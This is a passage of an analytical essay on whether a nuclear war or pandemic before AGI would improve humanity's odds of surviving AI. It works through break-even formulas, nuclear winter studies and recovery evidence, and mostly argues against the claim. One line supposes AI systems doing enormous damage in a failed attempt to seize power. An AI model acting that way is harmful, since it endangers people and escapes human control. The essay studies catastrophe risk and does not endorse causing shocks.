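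In an illustrative example, they set today's danger at 0.1% a year and let it rise by 2% a year for about another 25 years, which gives a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a shock that set progress back 50 years would lower it from 65% to about 63%, if the world then regrew at its old speed. That leaves out everything the shock itself might destroy, but 2 points is a small loss next to the gains that people hope for if they think a shock would improve the odds.

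The model's implications for the later attempt seem to me more damaging to the claim. In the model, spending on safety depends on people's wealth and the future they expect, not on past events. Survivors who had regained today's technology would therefore take exactly the precautions people take today, after decades of extra risk. A shock would help only if the survivors had something the model leaves out, such as better ideas about alignment or a lasting fear of disaster.

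The best-known objection is that AGI may arrive before the long-term benefits of growth do. When Aschenbrenner posted an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, in 2019, the commenter riceissa asked why its graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI were thinking of the next 20 to 100. He noted that faster growth seemed to make extinction more likely over the first hundred years. Another commenter answered that different assumptions would shorten the timescale to decades, but agreed that if AI came within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of growth would never arrive. Many people now expect AGI much sooner than that. On the 2024 numbers, it would arrive while the danger was still rising, well before wealth had made people very careful.

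Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that wealth may not make people cautious, because fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich they are. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* endorsed this criticism. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner add that people might permanently set an AI's values before they realise how dangerous growth has become, and then the extra spending on safety might never come. Both points weaken the case for growth, but they do little to support the claim that a shock would help. Survivors who feared conquest would face the same pressure to spend on dangerous technology, and they would be poorer.

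The formula above makes danger depend on the technology a society already has, but the main danger from AGI may come from building it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat that case separately. If developing each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, the speed of development doesn't affect the total risk, and only stopping for good avoids the risk from later technologies. A temporary setback then doesn't change the total risk unless people use the time to make the next technology safer. If developing several technologies at once is much more dangerous than developing them in turn, slower growth can reduce the risk.

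Defenders of delay can also point to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own acknowledgement that their basic result covers only changes of speed that affect everything relevant to risk equally. Yudkowsky argued that a slower world would favour safety research over dangerous AI. If he is right, the basic result doesn't apply, because a slowdown would change the direction of progress as well as its speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) maintain their position, though, writing in the abstract of a newer version that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive "and may easily be high".

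### The same choice after two thousand years

Arturo Macías, who thinks nuclear weapons already make the present world too dangerous to stay in for long, questions the point of a reset. He accepts that humanity would survive a first large nuclear war, but he expects that no open society would. Most people would live at the edge of subsistence under a military aristocracy whose main aim was to keep its firepower. Civilization would then develop again, and in perhaps 2,000 years people would once more have to decide whether to allow AGI.

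Macías wants AGI sooner because he hopes that a superhuman adviser with no nation of its own could settle conflict between human groups, which he regards as the alignment problem that is known to be lethal. On this view, a civilisation that delays AGI remains exposed to conflict between its governments, and one that has to rebuild after a war remains exposed for much longer.

He gives little support for his picture of the aftermath. When someone asked him why a nuclear war would bring social collapse when two world wars and the Chinese civil war had not, he replied that after a few billion deaths and the loss of electricity, collapse was too obvious to argue. He has a point about the scale, since none of those wars shut down farming and power across most of the world. But he gives no argument that mass death would lead to two thousand years of warlords. If recovery took 60 years instead,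 many of the survivors' children would remember life under something other than a military aristocracy.

A believer in delay could also answer his question about the point of delaying. Even if the later society faced the same choice with the same odds, some eighty generations who might otherwise never have existed would have lived in the meantime. Those lives are a reason to value the delay, even if most would be as harsh as he describes, but they would not improve the odds of surviving AGI.

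Another reader accepted much of what Macías said about nuclear danger but thought AI was even more dangerous. He would gladly tolerate ten more years of nuclear risk if researchers could spend them on alignment during an agreed pause, but a nuclear war would be a much worse way to gain that time.

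## The arithmetic of a second attempt

Someone can reject the odds claim without thinking that a shock would make AI more dangerous. On this view, humanity would rebuild, reach the same technology and take the same risk, so a nuclear war or severe pandemic would kill a great many people and change nothing else that matters. Macías holds this view, as did the person who replied to the 2021 comment about starting a nuclear war.

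If a later attempt at AGI would be just as dangerous as the present one, a shock makes survival slightly less likely, because humanity also has to live through the shock and the rebuilding. A shock improves the odds only if the later attempt is safer by enough to make up for those extra risks. How much safer it has to be depends mostly on how dangerous AGI is today.

### MacAskill's model of a rerun

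In a draft from December 2025, William MacAskill works out how much more danger humanity would face if it had to develop AGI twice. He defines a catastrophic setback as a catastrophe that returns civilisation to a level of technology it had at least 100 years earlier. In his model, the setback comes after people have built superintelligence and survived it. They lose it and have to go through the "time of perils" again, the period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. He calls the added danger Sisyphus risk, after the man in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

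A world with superintelligence could still collapse. MacAskill thinks rival states or companies might each control a superintelligent system, and that AI could make biological weapons cheap before anyone had built good defences. AI systems might also do enormous damage in a failed attempt to seize power.

Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe in the first run, and q the chance that a civilisation which survives that run later suffers a setback. If the rerun is as dangerous as the first run, then

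P(existential catastrophe) = p + (1−p) × q × p

The first p is the chance of failing the first time. The rest is the chance that humanity survives, suffers a setback and then fails the second time.

MacAskill takes Ord's total of about 17% as p and assumes that q is 10%. The possibility of a rerun then adds about 1.4 percentage points, for a total of 18.4%. The effect on nuclear war is proportionally larger. If there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war after AGI causes a setback, and the rerun carries a 10% risk, that adds 0.5 points to Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war, making it six times as important as it is under Ord's estimate.

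Setbacks could also happen more than once. Suppose each run ends in an existential catastrophe, a setback or lasting safety, and that a setback always returns humanity to the start. The chance that humanity eventually fails, E, is then

E = p + (1−p)q × E, which gives E = p / (1 − (1−p)q)

With p at 10% and q at 50%, E is about 18%, and humanity makes 1.8 attempts on average. As q gets close to 100%, so does E, even if p is small, because a civilisation that has to keep repeating a dangerous period will eventually fail to get through it.

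MacAskill also considers a rerun with a different level of risk. If AI risk is 5% now but would be 20% in a rerun, and q is 10%, the possible rerun adds about 2 percentage points, or 40% as much as the current AI risk. He finds a more dangerous rerun plausible because he thinks present society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, and a different society would therefore probably do worse. But if a race between a few companies is an unusually bad way to develop AGI, then by the same reasoning another society would probably do better.

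The 100-year threshold is not essential. One commenter on the draft thought losing even 10 years could mean repeating much of the danger. Another suggested defining a setback by whether it destroys every aligned superintelligence, regardless of how many years of progress it erases.

### A shock before AGI

MacAskill's results concern a setback after superintelligence, when humanity has already survived the danger once and has to face it again. They are not direct evidence against the odds claim, which is about a shock before AGI. Such a shock delays the danger, but humanity still faces it only once. A commenter on the draft made this point about climate change. He expected superintelligence to solve climate change, so any collapse that climate change caused would probably come before superintelligence and would not increase the number of times humanity has to align one.

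Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of destroying humanity now and would have a 20% chance in a second attempt. Out of 1,000 possible worlds without a shock, humanity survives in 500. If a setback follows superintelligence in all 500, the second attempt destroys humanity in 100 of them, leaving 400. If a shock comes before AGI instead, all 1,000 worlds face only the 20% risk, and humanity survives in 800. A setback after superintelligence can't raise the total above 500, even if the second attempt carries no risk, because humanity is already lost in the other 500.

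The 800 is too generous, because it assumes that humanity always recovers from the shock and meets no other disaster on the way. MacAskill does not work out the condition under which an earlier shock would help, and the one below is not his or any other published author's. It needs four probabilities:

- p is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if there is no shock.
- p2 is the chance that AI causes one in the rerun.
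- x is the chance that the shock itself ends in extinction or that civilisation never recovers.
- o is the chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe during the delay.

Without a shock, humanity survives with probability 1−p. With one, it has to survive the shock, then the delay, then the rerun. The shock therefore improves the odds only if

(1−x)(1−o)(1−p2) > 1−p

Solving for the risk in the rerun gives

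p2 < 1 − (1−p) / ((1−x)(1−o))

If x is 2% and o is 5%, humanity would have a 93.1% chance of reaching the rerun. The 2% and 5% are only illustrations, and the evidence on recovery and on the length of the delay could change either one a lot.

| AI risk without a shock | AI risk in the rerun must be below |
|---|---|
| 5% | No value is low enough |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 89% |

If AI risk is 10%, a second attempt would have to remove two thirds of it to improve humanity's chances. If the risk is below about 7%, even a perfectly safe second attempt would not be enough, because the shock and the delay would be more dangerous than AI.

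If p2 equals p, the condition fails whenever x or o is above zero. So a shock would not help if, as some people say, it only postpones the same gamble.

The condition slightly overstates the chance of survival without a shock, because it includes no danger other than AI on that path. That would be right only if AGI were about to arrive and an aligned one would immediately make humanity safe. If AGI were 20 years away, humanity would face 20 years of other dangers even without a shock, so the rerun would not have to be quite as safe as the table suggests. The condition also leaves out the setbacks in MacAskill's model, which could follow either attempt.

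The condition also leaves out the number of deaths. A shock that kills four billion people and one that kills four hundred million give the same result if they have the same effect on the four probabilities. The condition can therefore show whether a shock would improve humanity's odds, but not whether anyone should welcome it.

### Why the claim appeals to pessimists

With these values of x and o, humanity's chance of surviving the rerun has to be about 7.4% higher, in relative terms, than its chance of surviving AGI now. That means a rise from 90% to 96.7% for an optimist, but only from 10% to 10.7% for a pessimist. The pessimist needs fewer percentage points because the shock and the delay remove the same fraction of a smaller chance.

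Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree about how dangerous the shock is. The optimist expects the rerun to cut AI risk in half, from 10% to 5%, which lowers the overall chance of survival from 90% to about 88%. The pessimist expects a much smaller relative reduction in AI risk, from 90% to 80%, but this raises the overall chance of survival from 10% to nearly 19%. Only the pessimist should accept the odds claim, despite being more doubtful about what the delay can achieve.

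Larger dangers along the way increase the contrast. If x and o are both 10%, a shock can't help the optimist. Someone who puts AI risk at 50% needs the rerun to bring it below 38%, while the pessimist's limit only falls from 89% to 88%. Evidence that recovery is difficult should therefore change the minds of people with moderate views much more than those of people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed.

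Still, a low bar doesn't show that a second attempt would clear it. Many pessimists think alignment is extremely hard, which is also a reason to expect the second attempt to fail. If it lowered AI risk from 90% to 88%, the overall chance of survival would rise only from 10% to about 11%, after a shock that might have killed billions of people.

If the risk on the first attempt is 90%, a shock helps if the rerun risk is 88% and hurts if it is 90%. Nobody can predict how a rebuilt society would handle AGI that precisely. So a pessimist needs a reason to expect a large improvement to have any confidence that a shock would help.

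### Other dangers and repeated collapse

The 5% used for o was only an illustration. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, offers a way to see how such a figure could build up. He treats humanity as safe once it has settled other star systems, and estimates its chance of getting there without another collapse as

P(success) = (1 − r)^N

where r is the yearly chance that people use a technology that brings down civilisation, and N is the number of years they need. For r he tries 0.1% and 0.3%, based on published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and 1.6%, based largely on the near misses of the Cold War.

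Over 50 years, those rates add up to about 5%, 14% and 55%, so the 5% corresponds to his most hopeful rate. If o were 14%, someone who puts AI risk at 50% would need the rerun to bring it below about 41%. If o were 55%, no rerun could be safe enough for that person, and even someone who puts AI risk at 90% would need the rerun to bring it below about 77%.

These larger values of o are probably too high for this purpose. Arepo's rates include the risk from AI, and they measure the chance of a collapse, from which people might recover again. A society that had lost its laboratories and most of its weapons might also be fairly unlikely to destroy itself for a while. But the danger would return during rebuilding and remain every year until the rerun.

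Arepo also argues that each attempt makes the next one harder. People use up the most accessible fuels and ores first, so their successors take longer to reach the same technology. He calls this friction, and multiplies N by some factor for each collapse. If friction is 4, the next civilisation needs four times as many years and faces the same danger in each one.

| Yearly risk and years needed without friction | Present civilisation | Next one, friction 1.4 | Next one, friction 4 | Next one, friction 16 |
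|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 120 years | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% and 155 years | 80% | 52% | 16% | Close to 0 |

Some of the drop would occur whatever resources were left, because a successor civilisation would have to survive the whole dangerous period. The present one has already survived about 80 years of it since the first nuclear bombs, and Arepo counts only the years that remain. In the lower row, this difference alone would reduce the chance of success from 80% to about 63%, even if friction were 1.

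Arepo says friction is very hard to estimate, even to within a factor of ten. He is also considering a civilisation that collapses and has to develop through the modern age again. After a shock that set civilisation back only a few decades, people might still have most of their mines, machines and books, so friction might be slight.

His earlier models allow for repeated collapses. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, civilisation moves between a small number of states, such as preindustrial, industrial, time of perils and interstellar, with a probability for each move (a Markov chain). In the simplest version, a civilisation has the same prospects at a given level of technology no matter how many have collapsed before it. In the more detailed versions, those prospects can change with each collapse. One of these also tracks progress year by year, so an economic depression counts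 as a small step backwards.

Arepo (2023), in *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, then separated the present time of perils from all later ones, so that users could give them different odds. Arepo thought a later civilisation might do worse because it would have to survive its own version of the Cuban missile crisis and would have little or no fossil fuel to start from. But it might also do better, because it could study an earlier civilisation's technology and learn from at least one cataclysm.

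The calculators in *two tools for rethinking existential risk* turn such judgements into numbers. In one example, humanity has a 52% chance of eventually becoming interstellar from its present position, but only 28% from a later time of perils. A collapse that led to that later period would therefore be about 47% as bad as extinction for humanity's long-term prospects. The user supplies every probability, so the example assumes, rather than shows, that later attempts would be much harder. It also comes with a warning not to take it too seriously.

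These models provide little information about AI. Arepo accepts that his argument about resources is irrelevant if three things are true: AGI is not much more than a decade away, it will kill everyone if it goes wrong, and it will solve humanity's other problems if it goes well. Many people who are drawn to the odds claim believe something close to all three. The models still apply to the world after a shock, because AGI would then be decades away again. They can help estimate x and o, but can't show whether AI would be safer the second time.

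### Chance or ignorance

MacAskill's formula and the break-even condition both use a single number for AI risk, but a 50% risk can mean two different things. A commenter on MacAskill's draft compared a fair coin with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody knows which. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the first throw. If that throw comes up heads, the fair coin may still come up tails next time, but the other coin will always come up heads.

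AI risk is like the fair coin if the outcome depends on accidents, such as which company is ahead or whether an early failure frightens people in time. It is like the unknown coin if alignment is either so easy that any society using roughly today's methods would succeed, or so hard that any such society would fail.

MacAskill agreed that this point was important, because it weakens his own argument. If alignment is simply easy or hard, a civilisation that has survived superintelligence once knows that alignment is easy. It can expect to succeed again, so a rerun adds no AI risk, however many setbacks there are.

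Another commenter pointed out that the truth may lie in between. Suppose people think it equally likely that every attempt at AGI carries a 10% risk and that every attempt carries a 90% risk. The chance of failing the first attempt is then 50%. A civilisation that survives it can be 90% confident that it is in the safer situation, so its risk in a second attempt is only 18%.

Survivors of a shock before AGI have learned nothing from a first attempt, because nobody has made one. In the same example, their risk is still 50%, since delay alone doesn't reduce it. They get only one attempt, as they would have without the shock, so it is misleading to call the rerun a second chance.

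A shock can help only if something changes before the second attempt at AGI. If the outcome depends largely on accidents and on how people behave, a more cautious society could improve the odds, for example by testing longer or by not racing. If it depends only on whether alignment is easy or hard, the delay can help only in the hard case, because humanity would have survived the easy case anyway. In the hard case, people would have to use the extra years to find better methods, or refuse to build AGI until they have them.

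Arepo asked in a comment on his own essay whether the outcome of AI might be largely settled in advance in this way. The break-even condition shows how much would then depend on the delay. Let h be the chance that alignment is hard, meaning that humanity fails if it builds AGI on the present schedule, and let s be the share of hard cases that the delay turns into successes. Without a shock, humanity survives with probability 1−h. With one, it survives with probability

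(1−x)(1−o) × ((1−h) + h × s)

With x at 2% and o at 5% as before, and a 50% chance that alignment is hard, the delay has to rescue about 7% of the hard cases for humanity to break even. That threshold falls below 1% if the chance is 90%, and rises to about two thirds if the chance is 10%.

The delay could also make alignment fail in some cases where it would otherwise have been easy. Suppose ordinary care is enough in these cases, but a poor and frightened society fails one time in ten through carelessness. If easy and hard cases are equally likely, the delay would then have to rescue about 17% of the hard cases instead of 7%.

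The other dangers during the delay may also behave differently from AI. MacAskill suggested that the risk from biology is more a matter of chance than of ignorance. If so, surviving one decade with engineered viruses would be little guarantee of surviving the next, and each further decade before the second attempt would bring a new risk of a catastrophic pandemic, however difficult alignment is.

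## How long a shock would delay AI, and whether civilisation would recover

A shock could improve humanity's chances of surviving AGI only if it delayed AGI by decades, because the remaining alignment research might take that long. It would also have to leave enough people, knowledge and equipment for civilisation to rebuild. A catastrophe can easily be too small to cause such a delay, or so large that civilisation can't recover.

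A simple growth formula gives a sense of the scale. If the world loses a fraction f of its economic output and the economy then grows at a rate g each year, the time it takes to get back to its old level is

years to recover = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / g

| Output lost | Recovery at 2% growth a year | Recovery at 7% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 35 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 80 years | 23 years |
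| 90% | 115 years | 33 years |

The shock would delay AGI by roughly the time the world took to recover, because if AGI was five years away when the shock struck, it would still be about five years away after the recovery. Recovery time would depend on how fast economies grew. Income per head in rich countries has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, while Japan's grew by about 7% a year in the decade after the Second World War. The delay could be shorter or longer than the recovery time if AI returned sooner or later than the rest of the economy.

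A delay of decades therefore requires the world to lose about half its output and recover slowly, or to lose about four fifths and recover fast. World output has not fallen that far since industrialisation. It fell by about 3% in 2020 and by perhaps 15% in the worst years of the Great Depression. The evidence on larger shocks comes from computer models and from disasters that hit one country or century much harder than others.

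### How many people a nuclear war could starve

Researchers have modelled nuclear war in more detail than any other shock of this size, and in their models most deaths come from hunger. Soot from burning cities can block sunlight for years if it reaches the stratosphere, which is too high for rain to wash it out.

The climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues published the fullest estimate of the resulting famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, the five smaller ones from wars between India and Pakistan and the largest from a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia. They used the modelled weather to simulate harvests of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans, along with catches of sea fish, and then estimated how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war.

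| Soot in the stratosphere | Fall in crop calories worldwide | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the average temperature over farmland drops by almost 15°C at its lowest, and some cooling lasts more than ten years. The 5.3 billion people without food are about 80% of the 6.7 billion in the model, which uses 2010 population and food figures.

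The famine estimates depend heavily on how people respond. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, that stocks would run out in the first year, and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops or plant in warmer places. They also assumed that people would eat half the grain now fed to livestock. If people instead ate all of that grain, wasted no food and shared it equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. But the model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damaged roads and radioactive contamination, which would all worsen the famine.

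In the largest war, the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, would each lose about 99% of their food supply in the second year. It is hard to imagine anyone training large AI models in a country that has lost nearly all its food, so a delay of decades seems very likely. Australia could still feed itself, and more than a billion people worldwide would still be alive to rebuild.

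### The dispute over soot

All this depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about that even for a small war. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' studies of such a war. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, found that it would cause a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues, from Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, found only limited, short-lived cooling, mostly around the Arctic (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018).

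The two groups disagree about the fires. In a firestorm, many fires merge, and the rising column of hot air can carry soot very high. A fire that spreads with the wind lifts much less soot. In the Los Alamos simulation, only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, compared with 5 million tonnes in the smallest of Xia's wars.

Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos group had modelled a city with too little fuel and too much wind. They said the group had also left out the heat that clouds release as they form, which helps smoke rise, and had stopped the simulation too early. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos group ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel. It said its wind, at 2.4 metres a second, was light enough for a firestorm, but agreed that the heat from clouds needed more attention.

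Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists have tended to divide by employer since the 1980s. Those at universities and civilian agencies usually expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories usually doubt it. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an interest in the answer, because the threat of nuclear winter makes a first strike look suicidal. That is a reason to check their work carefully, but it isn't evidence about how modern cities burn. Both sides largely agree that the whole planet would cool substantially if a lot of soot reached the stratosphere.

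The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling and, as Ross notes, mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. It set out four sizes of war for future research, from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, which is less than half the 4,400 in Xia's largest war. The committee also thought countries were more likely to use about half their weapons than all of them.

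According to the National Academies, uncertainty builds up at every step from the first explosion to the effects on society, and is especially large for the fires and for how people, markets and governments would react. Its committee did not consider radioactive fallout. A United Nations panel should publish its own study in 2027, but for now nobody can say with much confidence whether a given war would cause a few bad harvests or kill most of the world's people.

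The essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* tries to quantify this uncertainty. Its author, a contractor for a charity that works on feeding people after disasters, calculated how much soot each side of the debate expects for a given explosive power. The two figures differ by a factor of about 68. He then combined a range covering both figures with forecasts of how many weapons a war would involve. He estimated that if anyone uses at least one nuclear weapon, there is about a 4% chance that the world could not grow enough food for everyone.

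On those figures, most nuclear wars would fall well short of causing a global famine. But the estimate probably understates hunger, because it assumes that adaptation would help as much as sharing food equally and wasting none. In a real famine, countries with spare food might keep it. The forecasts also include wars with only one or a few explosions, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a large war.

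Doubts about nuclear winter weaken the claim that a nuclear war would improve humanity's odds of surviving AGI. If little soot reaches the stratosphere, farming carries on in most of the world and fewer people starve, but countries outside the war can also keep building computers. It would be inconsistent to use the mild climate of the Los Alamos simulation to estimate how many people survive, and the severe climate of Xia's largest war to estimate how long AI is delayed.

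### How Japan's bombed cities recovered

Past wars offer some evidence on how quickly people rebuild. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied the Second World War bombing of Japan, which destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted and killed hundreds of thousands of people. For 114 cities, they compared population loss during the war with population growth afterwards, up to 1960.

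The typical city regained its prewar rank and share of Japan's population within about 15 years. This is evidence against a permanent effect from the bombing, which would have kept the cities that lost the most people small. Nagasaki was back on its prewar growth path by about 1960 and Hiroshima by about 1975. In a later paper, Davis and Weinstein found that cities usually also recovered the particular industries they had before the war.

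This might suggest that a bombed technology industry would grow back in much the same places, but it doesn't show how quickly, because Davis and Weinstein measured cities against one another. If every Japanese city had ended up half as rich as before, their method could still have shown a complete recovery. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's income per head had fallen by about half by 1945 and did not pass its earlier peak until the mid-1950s.

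Japan lost roughly 15 years of growth after one of the most destructive bombing campaigns in history. That is less than the claim requires, and Japan had advantages that survivors of a global collapse would not. It had a working government, harvests unaffected by soot, and American aid. It could also buy fuel and machinery abroad, and American spending during the Korean War brought its factories many orders. Without other countries to trade with, Japan would have taken much longer to repair the same destruction.

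### Why a pandemic would be different

A nuclear war destroys equipment as well as people, while a pandemic mainly kills people and leaves houses, power stations and factories standing. The economists Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor looked for this difference in European records going back to the fourteenth century. They compared interest rates and wages after pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people, including the Black Death, with those after major wars.

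After a pandemic, inflation-adjusted interest rates fell for about 20 years, until they were one and a half to two percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. They took roughly another 20 years to return to normal. Wages slowly rose. Neither happened after wars, when interest rates tended to rise if they changed at all.

Their explanation is that when a pandemic kills many workers but leaves farms and tools intact, labour becomes scarce and there is less need for new equipment, so wages rise and lenders earn less. Survivors may also save more because they fear another pandemic, which would push interest rates down further. After a war, people need to replace what they have lost, so investment pays well.

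These results are averages over mostly agricultural societies, where fields still yielded grain after their owners died, whereas a modern chip factory is useless without people who know how to run it. The averages are also weak evidence of how long a pandemic would set back technology, since interest rates can stay low for 40 years while inventors keep working.

A severe pandemic might make companies and governments want AGI more than they had before, which would weaken the claim that it would improve humanity's odds. If it killed a third of the workforce but left the data centres running, scarce, expensive workers could be a good reason to build machines that can replace them, and low interest rates could make long research projects cheaper.

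COVID-19 was a much weaker version of the same test. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Yet Stanford University's *AI Index* reports show that private investment in AI companies rose by about 9% in 2020 and then more than doubled in 2021. The number of newly funded AI companies fell in 2020, as it had in the two previous years. Chip shortages disrupted carmakers and other industries for much longer, but AI companies kept training larger models.

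COVID-19 can't show what a pandemic hundreds of times as deadly would do. During COVID-19, most programmers could work from home, governments spent heavily to keep businesses alive, and shops stayed stocked.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez has considered a pandemic that kills half of humanity without damaging infrastructure or the climate. One expert told her that some specialists expect the economy to collapse once 40% of people have died or stopped working. She and most of the experts she interviewed were more optimistic. She expects that with four billion people still alive, at least some regions would keep their power, water and food systems going.

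| | Nuclear war | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| What it destroys | People, buildings and equipment | Mainly people |
| Farming | Possibly a decade of failed harvests | Normal weather but fewer workers |
| What survivors lack | Food, energy and machines | Workers and specialists |
| Delay to AI for the same number of deaths | Probably longer | Probably shorter, unless essential skills die out |

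The last row is a judgement that follows from the other rows, and no study has tested it. If it is right, a pandemic would have to kill more people than a war to delay AI by the same number of years. A pandemic could also lead to war if desperate governments fought over food or blamed one another for the disease.

A pandemic could leave factories intact but kill everyone who knew how to operate them, and recovery might then be as slow as after a war. Suppose deaths fall at random and exactly 20 people know how to do some essential job. If a pandemic kills half the population, the chance that all 20 die is about one in a million. If it kills 90%, the chance is about 12%, and an advanced industry depends on many such jobs.

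### Why advanced AI might return late

An economy can recover most of what people need long before it can build frontier AI. Training a large model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which wear out. Making the chips takes extremely precise machines, very pure materials and special software, each with its own long list of suppliers. Running them takes data centres, fast networks and plenty of reliable electricity. Firms in many countries share this work, and much of their know-how exists only in the working habits of their staff.

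A long chain like this is more likely to fail than any one of its parts. If a product needs 20 inputs, each with an independent 95% chance of being available, the chance of having all 20 is about 36%. The real odds would differ, because one disaster can interrupt many supplies at once and because firms keep stocks and find substitutes. But the example illustrates why a world with electricity, running water and working farms might have no new advanced chips. The National Academies also warn that damage in one place could spread through global supply chains, finance and communications.

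Rodriguez is optimistic that critical systems such as food, water, power, transport and government would survive, but that isn't a reason to expect the same of AI. People can grow food in thousands of separate places, and one region can keep its power on when another fails. Making frontier chips, however, requires many distant regions to work well at the same time and to trust one another enough to trade.

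Population size matters too. Designing an advanced chip and building a factory for it costs so much upfront that the industry needs billions of customers or a very determined government. In Xia's largest war scenario, about 1.4 billion people survive. If their numbers grew by 2% a year, close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown, they would take about 80 years to reach 6.7 billion again. Nobody knows how many people it takes to support frontier AI, and it may be far fewer than 6.7 billion. A small but well-organised society might manage, especially if it could copy old designs.

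For milder disasters, the same facts point to a delay of years. Suppose a regional war or a bad pandemic stopped chip production for three years. AI companies could keep using the chips they had, improve their algorithms and outbid other industries for the remaining supplies. Once production restarted, they could order more chips. A frightened government might also give them priority, as Kawoomba's comment on cold wars suggests.

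A shock would therefore probably have to break the supply chain in many countries at once to delay AI by decades. Interrupting production wouldn't be enough if the people, firms and trade links that could restart it survived. Anything that kept the supply chain broken for decades would almost certainly also kill people by wrecking hospitals, farms and transport, so it is hard to imagine a catastrophe that delays AI that long without causing mass death.

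### How few survivors humanity would need

Even a collapse on that scale would probably not cause extinction. Rodriguez examined three catastrophes in detail, starting with the pandemic that kills half of humanity. The second kills 90%, destroys a lot of infrastructure and causes something like a nuclear winter, and she thinks extinction would still be very unlikely. The third kills 99.99%, leaving 800,000 people, and she thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

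Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups. For humanity to die out, every group would have to fail. With n groups, each with a probability w of dying out,

P(extinction) = w^n

Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead live in 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99% chance, the chance of extinction rises to 45%. But Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that a group that large would be almost certain to die out.

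The formula works only if the groups fail independently. A drought in one valley won't kill people on another continent, but a new disease or ten cold summers could hurt nearly everyone at once. Rodriguez points out that such correlation would make extinction more likely than her calculation implies. But even a very bad disaster would affect some regions much less than others.

Rodriguez also looked at whether modern people could feed themselves. Several groups of strong, well-equipped European explorers starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because they didn't know how to find food there. People who have always bought their food in shops could face the same problem. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers who already have many of the skills, and she estimates that leftover supplies would give some of the others between one and ten years to learn.

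The largest war Xia models would leave more than a thousand times as many survivors as the 800,000 in Rodriguez's worst case. Extinction soon after a nuclear war therefore seems unlikely, even if the more pessimistic climate scientists are right. However, Rodriguez calls her work a first step, and it covers only the first generation or so. It also doesn't consider a second catastrophe, such as another war among the survivors.

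### Whether they would rebuild

Humanity could survive a shock without recovering from it. A few million farmers could live for thousands of years without building a computer, and their descendants might never build one. The chance of that is part of x in the arithmetic of a second attempt.

In a separate essay on stagnation after a collapse, Rodriguez gives humanity at least a 97% chance of recovering, according to Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini's summary in their newsletter *Future Matters*. People invented agriculture independently several times, and the Industrial Revolution followed only about 10,000 years later. Survivors would also start with tools, materials and books that the first farmers never had. Severe and lasting environmental damage is the main thing that could make developing civilisation harder for them than for their ancestors.

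MacAskill reached a similar figure in his book *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks that even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people and left 8 million alive, the chance of eventually regaining today's technology would be well over 95%.

Both figures are judgements, because industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide. The historical argument is also weaker for industry than for farming. Agriculture started independently many times, but the Industrial Revolution began only once and then spread, so it might have needed some luck. Ten thousand years is short compared with the age of our species, but far longer than the extra 40 years that someone might hope a shock would give alignment researchers.

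MacAskill's estimate therefore counts any civilisation that "eventually" recovers, however long that takes. One that regains our technology after 2,000 years would qualify, even though everything we know about alignment might have vanished by then. The other dangers that make up o would also have more time to occur. A high chance of recovery means that a shock might not ruin humanity's long-term prospects, but the delay might still not be a useful length.

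People who doubt that recovery would be easy most often point to a shortage of fuel and metal. Arepo distinguishes between resources that people destroy and those they only scatter. Burning coal, oil and gas destroys them, while copper and phosphorus still exist after use but may end up spread thinly through soil and sea, where collecting them takes far more work than mining a rich ore.

Rodriguez and Carl Shulman reply, according to Arepo, that survivors would find an enormous amount of refined metal in abandoned cities. Getting steel from a ruined bridge takes less work than making it from ore. Survivors might even have an easier time than people did in the eighteenth century.

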